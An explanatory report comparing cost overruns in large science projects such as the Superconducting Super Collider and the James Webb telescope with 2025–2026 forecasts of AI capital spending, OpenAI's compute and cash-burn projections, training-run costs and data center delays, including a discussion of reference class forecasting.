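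Contracts protect a project if they are large enough and in the right places. The collider's laboratory boasted of 20,000 orders in 46 states worth nearly $800 million, an average of about $40,000 each. Physics Today reports that most were too small to impress legislators. In 1991 the Los Angeles Times suggested that such contracts might give the project "an all-but-unstoppable momentum". By the final vote, Texas had lost the speaker of the House, the chairman of the Senate finance committee and the president, all of whom had supported the collider.

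When a legislature rescues a large project without increasing the overall budget, smaller ones lose funding. The National Academies describe a large NASA mission whose cost growth delayed it and sharply slowed the next mission, because the yearly budget was nearly fixed. The $3.9 billion that NASA added to James Webb's estimate in 2011 would have paid for about 17 of the small missions in the Academies' comparison, at an average of $226 million each. NASA eventually moved the telescope out of the astrophysics budget and managed it separately. Scientists therefore have good reason to oppose overruns in other fields, as materials scientists did with the collider.

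Legislatures can also make an overrun worse by trying to save money. Congress gave the collider $133 million less than planned in fiscal 1993, and the project director calculated that the cut would add $200 million to the total cost unless Congress restored the money the next year.

A low estimate also makes later estimates less credible. In August 1993, three months after GAO had projected more than $11 billion, O'Leary told senators that the collider was "on schedule and, I believe, on budget", according to AIP's *Changes To Be Made in SSC Management* (1993). By then few opponents had reason to believe the department's figures. This distrust can spread to other projects. In 2017 the National Academies found that some people still attached a stigma to all large NASA science missions because of James Webb and the Curiosity rover.

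### The duty to report

In 2005, Congress added a requirement to NASA's authorization law that the agency report likely overruns. Once NASA finds that a program is likely to reach 15 percent cost growth or a six-month delay, it has 15 days to report to the House and Senate science committees. The report has to explain the cause, the remedy and the effect on other NASA programs. The effect on other programs matters most politically, because supporters of smaller missions learn from it what they stand to lose.

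If a program overruns its cost by more than 30 percent, NASA must stop spending on it after 18 months, except to close it down, unless Congress reauthorizes it. Supporters therefore need a majority to keep the program going, whereas a late project normally continues unless opponents find a majority to stop it.

The rule has two weaknesses. It depends on the current baseline, which NASA can replace. If a project with a development baseline of $1 billion grows to $1.4 billion and gets a new baseline at that figure, the next report isn't due until the cost reaches $1.61 billion, 61 percent above the original. The rule also doesn't apply before NASA sets a baseline. Mars Sample Return never had one, so its estimate could double without triggering the law. Congress still learned enough from independent reviewers and NASA's announcements to cancel it.

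### Is it rational to start with a low estimate?

A low estimate can benefit a project's promoters even if it makes cancellation more likely. Suppose a project has a 20 percent chance of approval with an honest estimate and a 60 percent chance with a low one, but 30 percent of projects approved on low estimates are later cancelled. The low estimate still gives the project a 42 percent chance of being finished, more than double its chance with the honest estimate.

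Because of sunk costs, underestimating costs to win approval works even on careful legislators. Suppose a telescope is worth $6 billion to the public and will cost $10 billion, but its sponsors promise to build it for $5 billion. Once the government has spent $5 billion, the remaining $5 billion buys something worth $6 billion, so finishing is the right decision, even though the project as a whole loses the public $4 billion.

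The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1967 that underestimating a project's difficulties can benefit everyone. His example was a paper mill in what is now Bangladesh. Some years after it opened, the bamboo forest that supplied it flowered and died. The managers found bamboo elsewhere and began experimenting with other crops, and the mill ended up with a more varied supply. If the planners had foreseen the disaster, they might never have built the mill. Hirschman called this the "hiding hand". People underestimate the difficulties, but they also underestimate their ability to solve them, so they attempt things out of ignorance that turn out well.

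Bent Flyvbjerg and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein replied in 2016 that Hirschman had studied only 11 projects. If he were right, projects that cost more than expected would usually also deliver more than expected. In their much larger sample, about four projects in five had higher costs and lower benefits than forecast, a pattern they called the "malevolent hiding hand".

Their test suits railways better than telescopes. Planners can forecast a railway's passengers and count them later, but nobody can forecast the value of a discovery, and some of the creativity that Hirschman admired produces results only after decades. Hubble cost about six times its early estimate, and few astronomers regret building it. But people remember Hubble because it succeeded, and the smaller missions that an overrun displaces might have made discoveries too. Excusing overruns because a telescope succeeded is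 therefore a poor way to choose the next one.

The Super Collider's low estimate didn't even help its promoters. In 1983 American physicists had considered a more modest plan, including a 4 to 5 TeV machine at Fermilab, near Chicago, for about $600 million. Riordan and colleagues believe that a collider with half the energy, or a billion-dollar extension of Fermilab, would probably have survived the budget cuts and found the Higgs boson, the particle that the LHC discovered in 2012. This is hindsight, since physicists in 1983 did not know that the Higgs would be light enough for a smaller machine to produce. But it was already clear that they were asking for an accelerator with more than 20 times the energy of any they had built.

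## Have forecasts of AI spending been too low for the same reasons?

Analysts have repeatedly underestimated how much the hyperscalers would spend, and OpenAI expects to burn 80 percent more cash in 2026 than it planned. Spending seems to have exceeded forecasts mainly because companies decided to buy more, which isn't a cost overrun. But part of the increase probably is an overrun, because renting AI chips became more expensive during 2026. Outsiders have also overestimated how much compute Anthropic used to train its models.

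### Capital spending in 2025 and 2026

The hyperscalers' capex rose from $97 billion in 2020 to $241 billion in 2024 and $416 billion in 2025, according to a chart by the investment company Vanguard. Analysts missed most of the recent growth. *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (Goldman Sachs, 2025) reports that analysts' consensus forecasts at the start of both 2024 and 2025 implied growth of about 20 percent for the year. By Vanguard's figures, spending grew by 56 percent in 2024 and 73 percent in 2025. Spending in 2025 was 44 percent higher than the $289 billion that 20 percent growth would have produced.

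The companies' own guidance was low too. In February 2025 Alphabet told investors it would spend about $75 billion that year. It spent $91.5 billion, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, an annual review of technology companies' spending.

Forecasts for 2026 have risen all year. Platformonomics collected the guidance that four companies gave early in the year. *Microsoft and Meta earnings previews* (Otto, 2026) gives the analysts' consensus in April, and Vanguard's chart gives a later one. The September figure comes from *Financing the AI Buildout*, by the economist Van Nieuwerburgh (2026). The October figure is a forecast by the market research firm TrendForce, reported in Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

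| Date in 2026 | Companies | 2025 spending | 2026 forecast | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the year | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft | $416 billion | $645 billion | 55% |
| April | Hyperscalers | $379 billion | $622 billion | 64% |
| By August | Hyperscalers | $416 billion | $777 billion | 87% |
| September | The first four and Oracle | Over $400 billion | Over $800 billion | About 100% |
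| October | Those five and four Chinese companies | $465 billion | $957 billion | 106% |

The dollar amounts aren't directly comparable, because the sources count different companies and treat leases differently. Microsoft alone acquired $29 billion of equipment through finance leases in 2025, which some counts leave out. The growth rates are easier to compare, but some of their rise comes from adding companies. For the original four, *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (Fortune, 2026) reported plans in October that add up to as much as $740 billion, 15 percent more than the early guidance. Even this comparison is rough, because Microsoft gives no guidance for the calendar year and Platformonomics had to guess its figure.

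Forecasts made only a few months ahead have been much more accurate. In February the research group Epoch AI projected that the hyperscalers would spend $155.1 billion in the first quarter. They spent $156.1 billion, as Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June. The companies had probably ordered most of that quarter's equipment before Epoch AI made its projection.

This pattern differs from the one in large science projects. An estimate for a space telescope goes wrong because engineers find problems in a machine that the agency has already decided to build, whereas forecasts of capital spending go wrong largely because the companies haven't yet decided what to build. In late 2024, for example, Microsoft slowed its data center construction, gave up leases on gigawatts of capacity and told investors that its spending would grow more slowly, but it reversed that guidance a quarter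 later. An analyst who believed the first announcement would have underestimated Microsoft's spending even if they knew exactly what a data center costs.

The record is also short. Hyperscaler capex fell by 3 percent in 2023, which gave forecasters some reason to expect modest growth. The low forecasts in 2024, 2025 and 2026 may therefore all reflect one surprise, the strength of demand for AI. They are weaker evidence of a permanent bias than 70 years of transport projects.

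### What analysts expect after 2026

The consensus among analysts is that spending will soon stop growing. Vanguard's chart shows spending of about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then $1.1–1.2 trillion a year until 2030. S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (September 2026) gives a matching total of $5.3 trillion more by 2030, after $1.1 trillion in the past five years.

Analysts may be right that spending will plateau. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the planned American data centers would require investment of about 3.6 percent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than the country's canal, railroad or highway booms took. But analysts may also be predicting a plateau because the companies have given them little guidance beyond 2027. The forecasts of 20 percent growth in 2024 and 2025 were similarly cautious, and both were far too low.

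Analysts disagreed even about 2027. Read reports in *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth* that in July the bank UBS expected spending to grow 25 percent in 2027 and 6 percent in 2028. In October TrendForce raised its forecast of growth in 2027 from 50 to 60 percent. From a base of $800 billion, 25 percent growth would bring spending in 2027 to $1.0 trillion, and 60 percent would bring it to $1.28 trillion.

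In November some investors began to talk about lower spending. The fund manager Stephanie Link told CNBC that data centers might cost only $3 trillion to $4 trillion through 2030, not the $7 trillion projected earlier. Thoelcke (2026), in *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power*, presents her remark as part of a wider cut in forecasts by Wall Street analysts, but one manager's guess on television is poor evidence of that.

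Bloomberg Intelligence provided better evidence in early December, when it cut its forecasts. The largest cut was for neoclouds, smaller companies such as CoreWeave that specialize in renting out AI chips. It lowered their expected capex through 2030 by about 40 percent, from $1.27 trillion to $755 billion (何, 2026, *新型態雲端資本支出預測大砍近四成 AI資料中心擴建腳步放緩*). Bloomberg Intelligence also cut its forecasts of data center spending by 11 percent for Microsoft and by only 2 percent for Amazon.

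The 40 percent cut removes about $515 billion, only roughly 8 percent of the $6.6 trillion that analysts had expected neoclouds and hyperscalers to spend together. Bloomberg Intelligence still expects their combined spending to grow by about 40 percent in 2027 and by less than 10 percent in 2028.

Its analysts blamed trouble with construction, permits and financing, along with high interest rates. Similar problems make a telescope more expensive because the agency has to finish it, but a neocloud that can't borrow or build buys fewer chips. Rising costs can therefore make a spending forecast too high, so capex below expectations doesn't necessarily mean that AI has become cheaper.

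### OpenAI's compute targets

OpenAI has given several very different figures for its future spending on compute. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over the next eight years. In February 2026 the company told investors that its target was about $600 billion by 2030. In July, *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026) reported a 25 percent increase. A company presentation from the same month gave a higher figure, $856 billion, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026).

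| Date | Amount | What it covers | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | $1.4 trillion | Commitments over eight years | $175 billion |
| February 2026 | $600 billion | Compute, by 2030 | $120 billion |
| July 2026 | $750 billion | Compute, by 2030 | $150 billion |
| July 2026 | $856 billion | Compute and infrastructure, 2026–2030 | $171 billion |

The last column assumes that "by 2030" means the five years from 2026 to 2030. On that basis, OpenAI's plans in July were about as large per year as its commitments in November 2025, although the total was almost 40 percent lower. The averages are crude, because OpenAI expects to spend much more in later years, and the November commitments cover more of those years. Even so, much of the apparent fall from $1.4 trillion comes from counting fewer years.

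The July presentation's figure of $856 billion is 43 percent above the February target of $600 billion. Stan warns that the presentation includes infrastructure, so some of the gap may come from counting more kinds of spending. Hess reports that OpenAI raised its projection to $750 billion to give its models an edge over competitors, which means it decided to buy more. For the whole increase to be an overrun, the expected price of compute would have had to rise by 43 percent in five months.

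OpenAI also had different audiences for the two figures. It gave the February figure to investors, who were worried about its spending, and presented it as a moderation. It prepared the July presentation for a computing deal, and a supplier of compute would presumably like a customer to have large plans. The sponsor of a telescope nearly always gains from a low estimate, but an AI lab can gain from giving a low figure to one audience and a high figure to another. There is no evidence that OpenAI misstated either figure. If strategic misrepresentation does occur in AI, though, it won't necessarily make spending forecasts too low.

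### OpenAI's cash burn

Cash burn is the amount by which a company's spending exceeds the cash it takes in. OpenAI burned $8 billion in 2025, and in February it expected to burn about $25 billion in 2026, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *OpenAI烧钱速度失控？* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), citing people familiar with the company's finances, reports that OpenAI now expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, roughly 80 percent more than it expected in February, and another $40 billion in 2027. Spending accelerated sharply in the second half of the year.

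An 80 percent increase in cash burn doesn't mean that costs were 80 percent above plan. OpenAI expects revenue of about $35 billion this year, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*. Suppose it had planned for that revenue all along and received all of it in cash:

planned spending = 35 + 25 = $60 billion

actual spending = 35 + 45 = $80 billion

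increase in spending = 80 ÷ 60 − 1 = 33 percent

Cash burn is the difference between spending and revenue, both of which are large, so a moderate error in forecasting either one becomes a large percentage error in the burn. A telescope has no revenue, so its overrun isn't magnified in this way. Comparing OpenAI's 80 percent with the James Webb Space Telescope's 95 percent would therefore be a mistake, and it would also ignore how much of OpenAI's extra money bought extra compute.

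OpenAI's longer forecast fell, however. In May it projected a total cash burn of about $305 billion from 2026 to 2030, and in July only $278 billion, although its planned spending on compute had gone up. Stan explains that partners are financing much of the construction, so their spending doesn't appear in OpenAI's cash flow until OpenAI pays them. The $27 billion improvement may not have lasted, because if the July projection still assumed a burn of $25 billion for 2026, the new figure for this year alone cancels $20 billion of that improvement.

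The forecast through 2030 depends at least as much on revenue as on costs. OpenAI expects its revenue to triple to about $105 billion in 2027 and to reach $350 billion in 2030. If revenue grew at a steady rate, it would total about $850 billion from 2027 through 2030. A 10 percent shortfall would be $85 billion, which would raise the projected burn from $278 billion to about $363 billion unless OpenAI cut its spending.

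AI companies most resemble the sponsors of railways in this respect. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein found that most of the projects in their sample cost more and delivered smaller benefits than forecast. A lab that overestimates its revenue will underestimate its cash burn even if it forecasts its spending correctly. So far the error seems to have been in forecasts of spending, since OpenAI's forecast of its 2026 revenue barely changed between July and December.

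### Splitting the increase into price, quantity and scope

Working out how much of the extra spending is overrun requires a price for AI capacity. Data centers are usually measured by their power. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a campus with one gigawatt (GW) of power costs about $41 billion. His example is a campus of 200 megawatts, a fifth of that size:

| Part of a 200-megawatt campus | Cost |
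|---|---|
| Chips, racks and other computing equipment | $5.6 billion |
| Buildings and cooling | $2.2 billion |
| Additional power infrastructure | $0.4 billion |
| Total | $8.2 billion |

Other estimates range widely. Analysts at Bernstein use $36 billion per gigawatt, while Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, puts the cost at $60 billion to $80 billion, according to The Daily Star's *AI dreams crash into stark $7tn reality*. Outsiders who don't know which price a company assumed can't calculate its overrun precisely.

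Still, most of the growth in hyperscaler capex between 2025 and 2026 must come from larger purchases rather than higher prices. Capex will have roughly doubled, from just over $400 billion to about $800 billion. If the companies had bought no more capacity than the year before, the price of a gigawatt would also have had to double, from $41 billion to about $82 billion, which is more than Huang's highest figure. If the price had risen by 20 percent, they would have bought about 1.7 times as much capacity.

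The same reasoning is persuasive for the 2025 forecasts. The companies spent 44 percent more than analysts expected, so prices alone could explain the gap only if they were also 44 percent higher than expected. The reasoning is less conclusive for 2026, because the four largest companies raised their spending plans by about 15 percent during the year, and an unexpected price increase of the same size could explain all of that.

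The evidence on prices is mixed. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the cost of computing was plummeting because of better chips and software, but that usage was growing even faster. Epoch AI's June newsletter cites an estimate that the world's AI chips could process 3 to 4 times as many tokens, or pieces of text, each year, while demand was growing about tenfold. Capex has at most doubled each year, so each dollar seems to be buying more output. Some of that improvement comes from more efficient models rather than cheaper equipment.

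Renting chips, however, became more expensive in 2026. CoreWeave's prices for two older generations of Nvidia chips rose by 30 to 50 percent in one quarter, and Oracle renewed expiring contracts at a 20 percent premium. A lab that pays more to keep using the same chips has a real cost overrun. The increases may not last, since by early December The Information reported unsold servers and falling rental rates.

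Higher rents could explain part of OpenAI's extra cash burn. The company had committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI (2026). If the price of all that compute had risen by the 20 percent premium Oracle charged, OpenAI would have paid an extra $10 billion, or half of the $20 billion by which it will miss its February forecast. The real share is probably much smaller, because Oracle charged the premium only on expiring contracts and OpenAI presumably agreed on most of its prices in advance. The rest would be money that OpenAI chose to spend on additional compute, staff and other things.

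Capex is an imperfect measure of AI spending because it includes things that have little to do with AI. About $38 billion of Amazon's $134.7 billion in capex in 2025 went to warehouses, satellites and other parts of the company outside its cloud business. According to Axios, some of the hyperscalers' money also goes to maintaining existing systems, or to leases and power contracts for capacity they will use later.

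Second, the amount of compute in a gigawatt varies. Suppose a new generation of chips raises the cost of a gigawatt from $41 billion to $50 billion but performs twice as many calculations with the same power. The data center then costs 22 percent more per gigawatt than estimated, but 39 percent less per calculation. Cost per calculation is the relevant measure for forecasting AI progress.

Changes in data center cost models can also be mistaken for changes in prices. Epoch AI lowered its estimate of the yearly cost of owning an AI data center from $10.8 million to $8.5 million per megawatt. But the newer model assumes a facility ten times as large, different servers and updated prices, so the 21 percent decline isn't a measured fall in prices. The estimate also depends heavily on how long the equipment lasts. A one-gigawatt data center would cost about $13 billion a year with a three-year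 equipment life and $7 billion with a seven-year life.

AI spending looks more like the sequencing example, in which a laboratory doubles its purchases every year while the price falls, than like the James Webb telescope. Early forecasts of 2025 capex were too low mostly because companies bought more than expected. For 2026, the split between larger purchases and cost overruns is uncertain, and overruns may make up a tenth or more of some labs' bills. Comparing planned and actual prices would resolve this, but none of the companies has published them.

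Some of the causes of low estimates in public projects have counterparts in forecasts of AI spending. Analysts, like the engineer with the ten-part telescope, seem to forecast the most likely outcome and give too little weight to large surprises. Deception and selection are less likely to explain the low capex forecasts, because the analysts who made them weren't competing for approval to build anything. Both could matter more for individual data centers, whose developers compete for customers and finance.

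### Smaller training runs than outsiders assumed

Forecasters often describe a model by its training compute, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train it. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), written in December by Anthropic's chief science officer, says that the company trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. It adds that public estimates had typically been too high, and that better algorithms had contributed more to recent progress than additional compute had.

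One of those estimates came from Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling on the forum LessWrong. He had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. After the announcement, he considered a figure about four times lower in a discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). His hardware estimate fell only by half, from the equivalent of 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 25,000, because he also concluded that Anthropic had probably used a more precise number format, which takes more chip time per operation. An error in estimated FLOP therefore doesn't imply an equally large error in estimated cost.

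Nesov also pointed out that Anthropic's statement covers "most" of its models. The largest, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10^26 FLOP. Outsiders also can't apply the correction to every lab. Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), and labs usually keep their training compute secret.

A rough calculation shows what 10^26 FLOP costs. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and in practice a lab might use 40 percent of that. Suppose that an hour on one chip costs $2:

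10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^15) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours

69 million × $2 = about $140 million

Anthropic's earlier statements fit this scale. In a 2025 message that Willison (2025) reproduced, the company said that Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 FLOP model, that it had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that future models would be much bigger.

These figures let us check two well-known projections from 2024. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown by 2.4 times a year since 2016. It projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027, which implies a little over $400 million in 2026. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models cost far less than that if the calculation above is roughly right. But the projection was about the largest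 runs, and may still prove correct. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next very large model will use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, which would cost around $2 billion at the same price per operation.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a bolder forecast in *Situational Awareness* (2024), that worldwide investment in AI would reach about $500 billion a year by 2026. That was too low, since the five American hyperscalers alone are on course to spend more than $800 billion, mostly on AI. He also expected the largest training cluster of 2026 to need about a gigawatt of power and cost tens of billions of dollars, which is consistent with Van Nieuwerburgh's $41 billion.

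Total spending can exceed the forecasts while training runs fall short of them, because a single run is a small part of what a lab buys. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. A run of 10^26 FLOP at $140 million would be about 1.4 percent of that. Much of the rest presumably went to research experiments and to running Claude for customers, so a forecaster can't infer the next model's size from total spending.

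## Are AI data centers late and over budget by the standard of comparable projects?

AI data centers often open later than planned. By one estimate the average delay is 34 percent, which is close to the average for coal and gas power plants and about half the average for nuclear plants. It is unclear whether they also go over budget, because their owners rarely publish both a budget and a final cost. In 2026, news reports claimed that half of the year's new capacity would be late or cancelled, but that figure includes many projects that were not yet under construction.

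### How reference class forecasting works

Reference class forecasting, the method Webre used on the Super Collider, ignores a project's details and forecasts its outcome from how similar projects turned out. *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) divides the method into three steps. A forecaster chooses completed projects comparable to the new one, works out how their overruns were distributed, and uses that distribution to correct the new estimate. The size of the correction depends on how much risk the sponsor will accept.

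The British Department for Transport adopted the method in 2004. For roads, the reference class was 172 completed projects, and 80 percent of them overran their budgets by 32 percent or less. A sponsor who accepts a 20 percent risk of going over budget should therefore add 32 percent, so an estimate of £100 million becomes a budget of £132 million. Planners call the added percentage an uplift.

| Type of project | Uplift for a 50% risk of overrun | Uplift for a 20% risk |
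|---|---|---|
| Roads | 15% | 32% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 23% | 55% |
| Rail | 40% | 57% |

For other types, the department had only rough ranges, such as 4 to 51 percent for buildings and 10 to 200 percent for computer systems.

The 50 percent column is too low for sponsors who fund many projects, although Flyvbjerg recommends it to them because savings on some projects can pay for overruns on others. The average overrun is above the median, so the savings wouldn't cover the overruns. Bridges and tunnels overran by 34 percent on average, so a government that added only 23 percent to each budget would run short.

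The engineering firm Arup first used the uplifts in October 2004, when it reviewed plans for a tram line in Edinburgh. The promoter had taken a base estimate of £255 million and added 25 percent for contingency and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. With the rail uplifts, the line needed £357 million for an even chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80 percent chance. Arup thought even these figures were probably too low, because the uplifts are meant for projects at the point of approval and the tram was at an earlier stage.

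*Delusion and Deception* describes a version for forecasters who have some confidence in their own estimate. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) moves that estimate part of the way toward the average of the reference class, depending on how well such estimates have predicted results in the past:

corrected estimate = class average + predictability × (own estimate − class average)

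Suppose a team expects to build a data center for $8 billion, and similar ones cost $10 billion on average. If predictability is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the corrected estimate is $9 billion.

### Does the method improve forecasts?

Kahneman was once on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The team estimated that it would need 18 to 30 months. One member, a curriculum expert, then recalled that about 40 percent of similar teams had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished after eight years.

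Experiments support this too. In one that Flyvbjerg describes, new college students expected on average to do better than 84 percent of their classmates. Another group first answered questions about their own entrance scores and those of their peers, and their average rating was 20 percent lower, though still too high.

Evidence from construction is harder to interpret. None of the several hundred transport forecasts that Flyvbjerg and his colleagues had reviewed used the method, so their data could not show whether it beat the alternatives. Comparing overruns before and after a government adopts the method can also mislead. A railway estimated at £100 million that ends up costing £140 million has a 40 percent overrun. Adding a 40 percent uplift to the estimate eliminates the overrun, but taxpayers still pay £140 million. The larger budget may even encourage waste if contractors know about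 the extra money.

Sponsors can also cancel out the correction. If they know that a reviewer will add 40 percent, they can cut a £100 million estimate to £71 million, and the corrected figure will still be about £100 million. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, points out that the method was developed to correct honest mistakes, while public projects are under political pressure. Flyvbjerg accepts that it will achieve little against deliberate understatement unless independent reviewers check the forecasts and sponsors are penalized for misleading ones. This problem matters less for AI forecasters, who can correct a developer's schedule without the developer's help.

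According to the UK government's *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals*, conventional methods can estimate the median or most likely cost accurately. If so, a reference class is most useful for showing how large the overruns are when projects go badly.

### Which projects do data centers resemble?

Atif Ansar, an Oxford researcher, says that nine in ten data centers are late, by 34 percent on average, according to Fierce Network's *Optimism could kill the data center boom*. At that rate, a build planned for two years takes about 32 months. Ansar co-founded Foresight, which sells scheduling software to data center builders and others. Foresight got its data in confidence from the private equity firms that finance the projects, so outsiders can't check which projects it covers.

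The answer is very different for other reference classes. The power plant figures below come from the *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), about a dam in Canada, and the cost figure for computer systems comes from *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022).

| Reference class | Average cost overrun | Average delay | A $10 billion project costs | A two-year build takes |
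|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power plants | 122% | 65% | $22.2 billion | 40 months |
| Hydroelectric dams | 96% | 44% | $19.6 billion | 35 months |
| Computer systems | 80% | – | $18.0 billion | – |
| Coal, gas and oil power plants | 31% | 36% | $13.1 billion | 33 months |
| Wind farms | 13% | 22% | $11.3 billion | 29 months |
| Solar farms | 1% | 0% | $10.1 billion | 24 months |
| Data centers (Ansar) | – | 34% | – | 32 months |

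Even for one type of project, the average overrun depends on the sample. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024* (2024) puts the average cost overrun of coal, gas and oil plants at 18 percent rather than 31 percent. It also shows that the risk of a very large overrun varies by type of project, since 55 percent of nuclear plants went over budget by more than half, while no solar farms did. Only 3 percent of nuclear plants stayed within budget, compared with 61 percent of solar farms.

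The average cost overrun for computer systems is especially unreliable, because a few enormous overruns can dominate it. One small project had a budget of $1,500 and cost $425,000.

None of these classes consists of standardized warehouses, but solar farms are a reasonable substitute because builders install the same simple units over and over. Ansar says data centers are similar enough to each other for a company to plan one carefully and reuse the schedule. But a data center with its own gas turbines is partly a power plant, and its design can go out of date during construction. *The Great AI Infrastructure Buildout* (Ansar, Lezak and Wolf, 2026) notes that a 2023 building with air cooling for 30 kilowatts per rack may need liquid cooling for 100 kilowatts per rack by 2026.

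Choosing the reference class is the weakest step because it largely determines the forecast. Forecasters can predict a 16-month delay by choosing nuclear plants or no delay by choosing solar farms, so they can pick the class that fits what they already expect of AI. Flyvbjerg's rule is that the class should be broad enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable. Too few gigawatt-scale AI campuses are complete to form their own class, so forecasters have to use projects from other industries. Nuclear plants seem a poor choice, since a data center has no reactor and its builders can open it one building at a time. Ordinary power plants are probably more comparable, and their average delay of 36 percent nearly matches Ansar's figure.

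### The dispute over 2026

Sightline Climate (2026), a company that sells data on energy projects, tracked 777 data centers of more than 50 megawatts announced since 2024. Developers planned to open at least 16 gigawatts (GW) of this capacity in 2026, but Sightline expected 30 to 50 percent of it not to open by the end of the year. In February, only 5 GW was under construction and up to 11 GW showed no sign of construction, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Data centers typically take 12 to 18 months to build, so builders would have to work unusually fast to open most of the 11 GW in 2026.

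Even if half of the 16 GW in Sightline's forecast were late, 8 GW would still open, more than the record of nearly 6 GW set in 2025. Delays were already common that year. Of 110 projects due in 2025, 26 percent were late and another 10 percent quietly changed their target dates, according to Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026).

SynMax, which sells satellite analysis to investors and suppliers, examined the building sites and estimated in April that about 40 percent of the American sites due in 2026 would be more than three months late, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* (2026). One was a ten-building, 1.4 GW campus for OpenAI in Shackelford County, Texas, due in the second half of the year. Images from early April showed six cleared plots and signs of building on only one. OpenAI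 and Oracle, which is developing the site, said it was on schedule.

Ansar and colleagues compared expected capacity with what builders delivered, mostly in 2024:

| Region | Expected | Delivered | Share delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America, main markets | Over 3,000 MW | 1,749 MW | 58% |
| Europe, five largest markets | 467 MW | 244 MW | 52% |
| Europe, a wider count | 937 MW | 655 MW | 70% |
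| Asia-Pacific | 4,200 MW | 1,600 MW | 38% |

This table is weak evidence of delay. The North American row compares everything under construction with one year's deliveries. If every data center took 18 months and finished on time, builders with 3,000 MW under construction would deliver 2,000 MW a year, or 67 percent of that total. The row for Europe's five largest markets compares nine months of deliveries with what seems to be a full year's forecast. For Asia-Pacific, the expected figure is an average through 2030, and a growing industry should fall below that average in its first year.

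In June, analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis disputed the claim that half of the year's capacity was in trouble. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) write in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* that their forecast of what hyperscalers would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1 percent in six months. Their forecast for buildings that other companies would rent out had changed by less than 5 percent. They argue that Sightline counts speculative projects that no careful forecaster would have expected in 2026.

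Their examples are persuasive. Energy Abundance announced a 5 GW campus, with 300 MW to open in 2026, but satellite images show no construction. Cloudburst planned to open 50 MW of a 1.2 GW site in Texas in 2026, and some public estimates counted the full 1.2 GW. They also say that the two largest hyperscalers alone had more than 5 GW under construction in the United States, as much as Sightline had counted in total.

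But a stable forecast can still be inaccurate, and SemiAnalysis had already allowed for delays in its forecast. Sightline compares progress with the dates developers announced, while SemiAnalysis compares it with its own expectations, so both can be right. Similarly, the telescope with three baselines had a different overrun against each one.

Brandsaas, Garcia and colleagues (2025), who work for the Federal Reserve and have no data to sell, studied American projects from 2003 to 2025 in *Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data*. They found that developers abandon about 33 percent of planned data centers, nearly all before construction starts. Sightline had recorded nine cancellations among its 777 projects, or about 1 percent. If the historical rate still holds, many of the projects that Sightline expects to be late will never open. Developers have little reason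 to announce cancellations. Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* reports that they often announce several projects at once to see which gets permits and power fastest.

Some sources that appear to confirm Sightline's figure only repeat it. Ansar and colleagues cite Sightline when they say that half of the projects due in 2026 may be late. In July the energy data firm Currence published an estimate of 30 to 50 percent (Patrizio 2026, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*). Currence gave the same totals that Sightline had given months earlier, which were 777 projects and 190 GW, with 5 GW under construction.

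Everyone who made these estimates, apart from the Federal Reserve economists, has a commercial interest in the subject. Sightline, SynMax and SemiAnalysis sell data that is more valuable if investors distrust what developers announce. SemiAnalysis also gains if investors distrust its rivals. Marex, a commodities broker, funds the Oxford research program and employs one of the paper's authors, and its clients trade the copper and energy whose prices the paper discusses. These interests don't make the estimates wrong, but most of the underlying data is private, which makes the estimates hard for outsiders to check.

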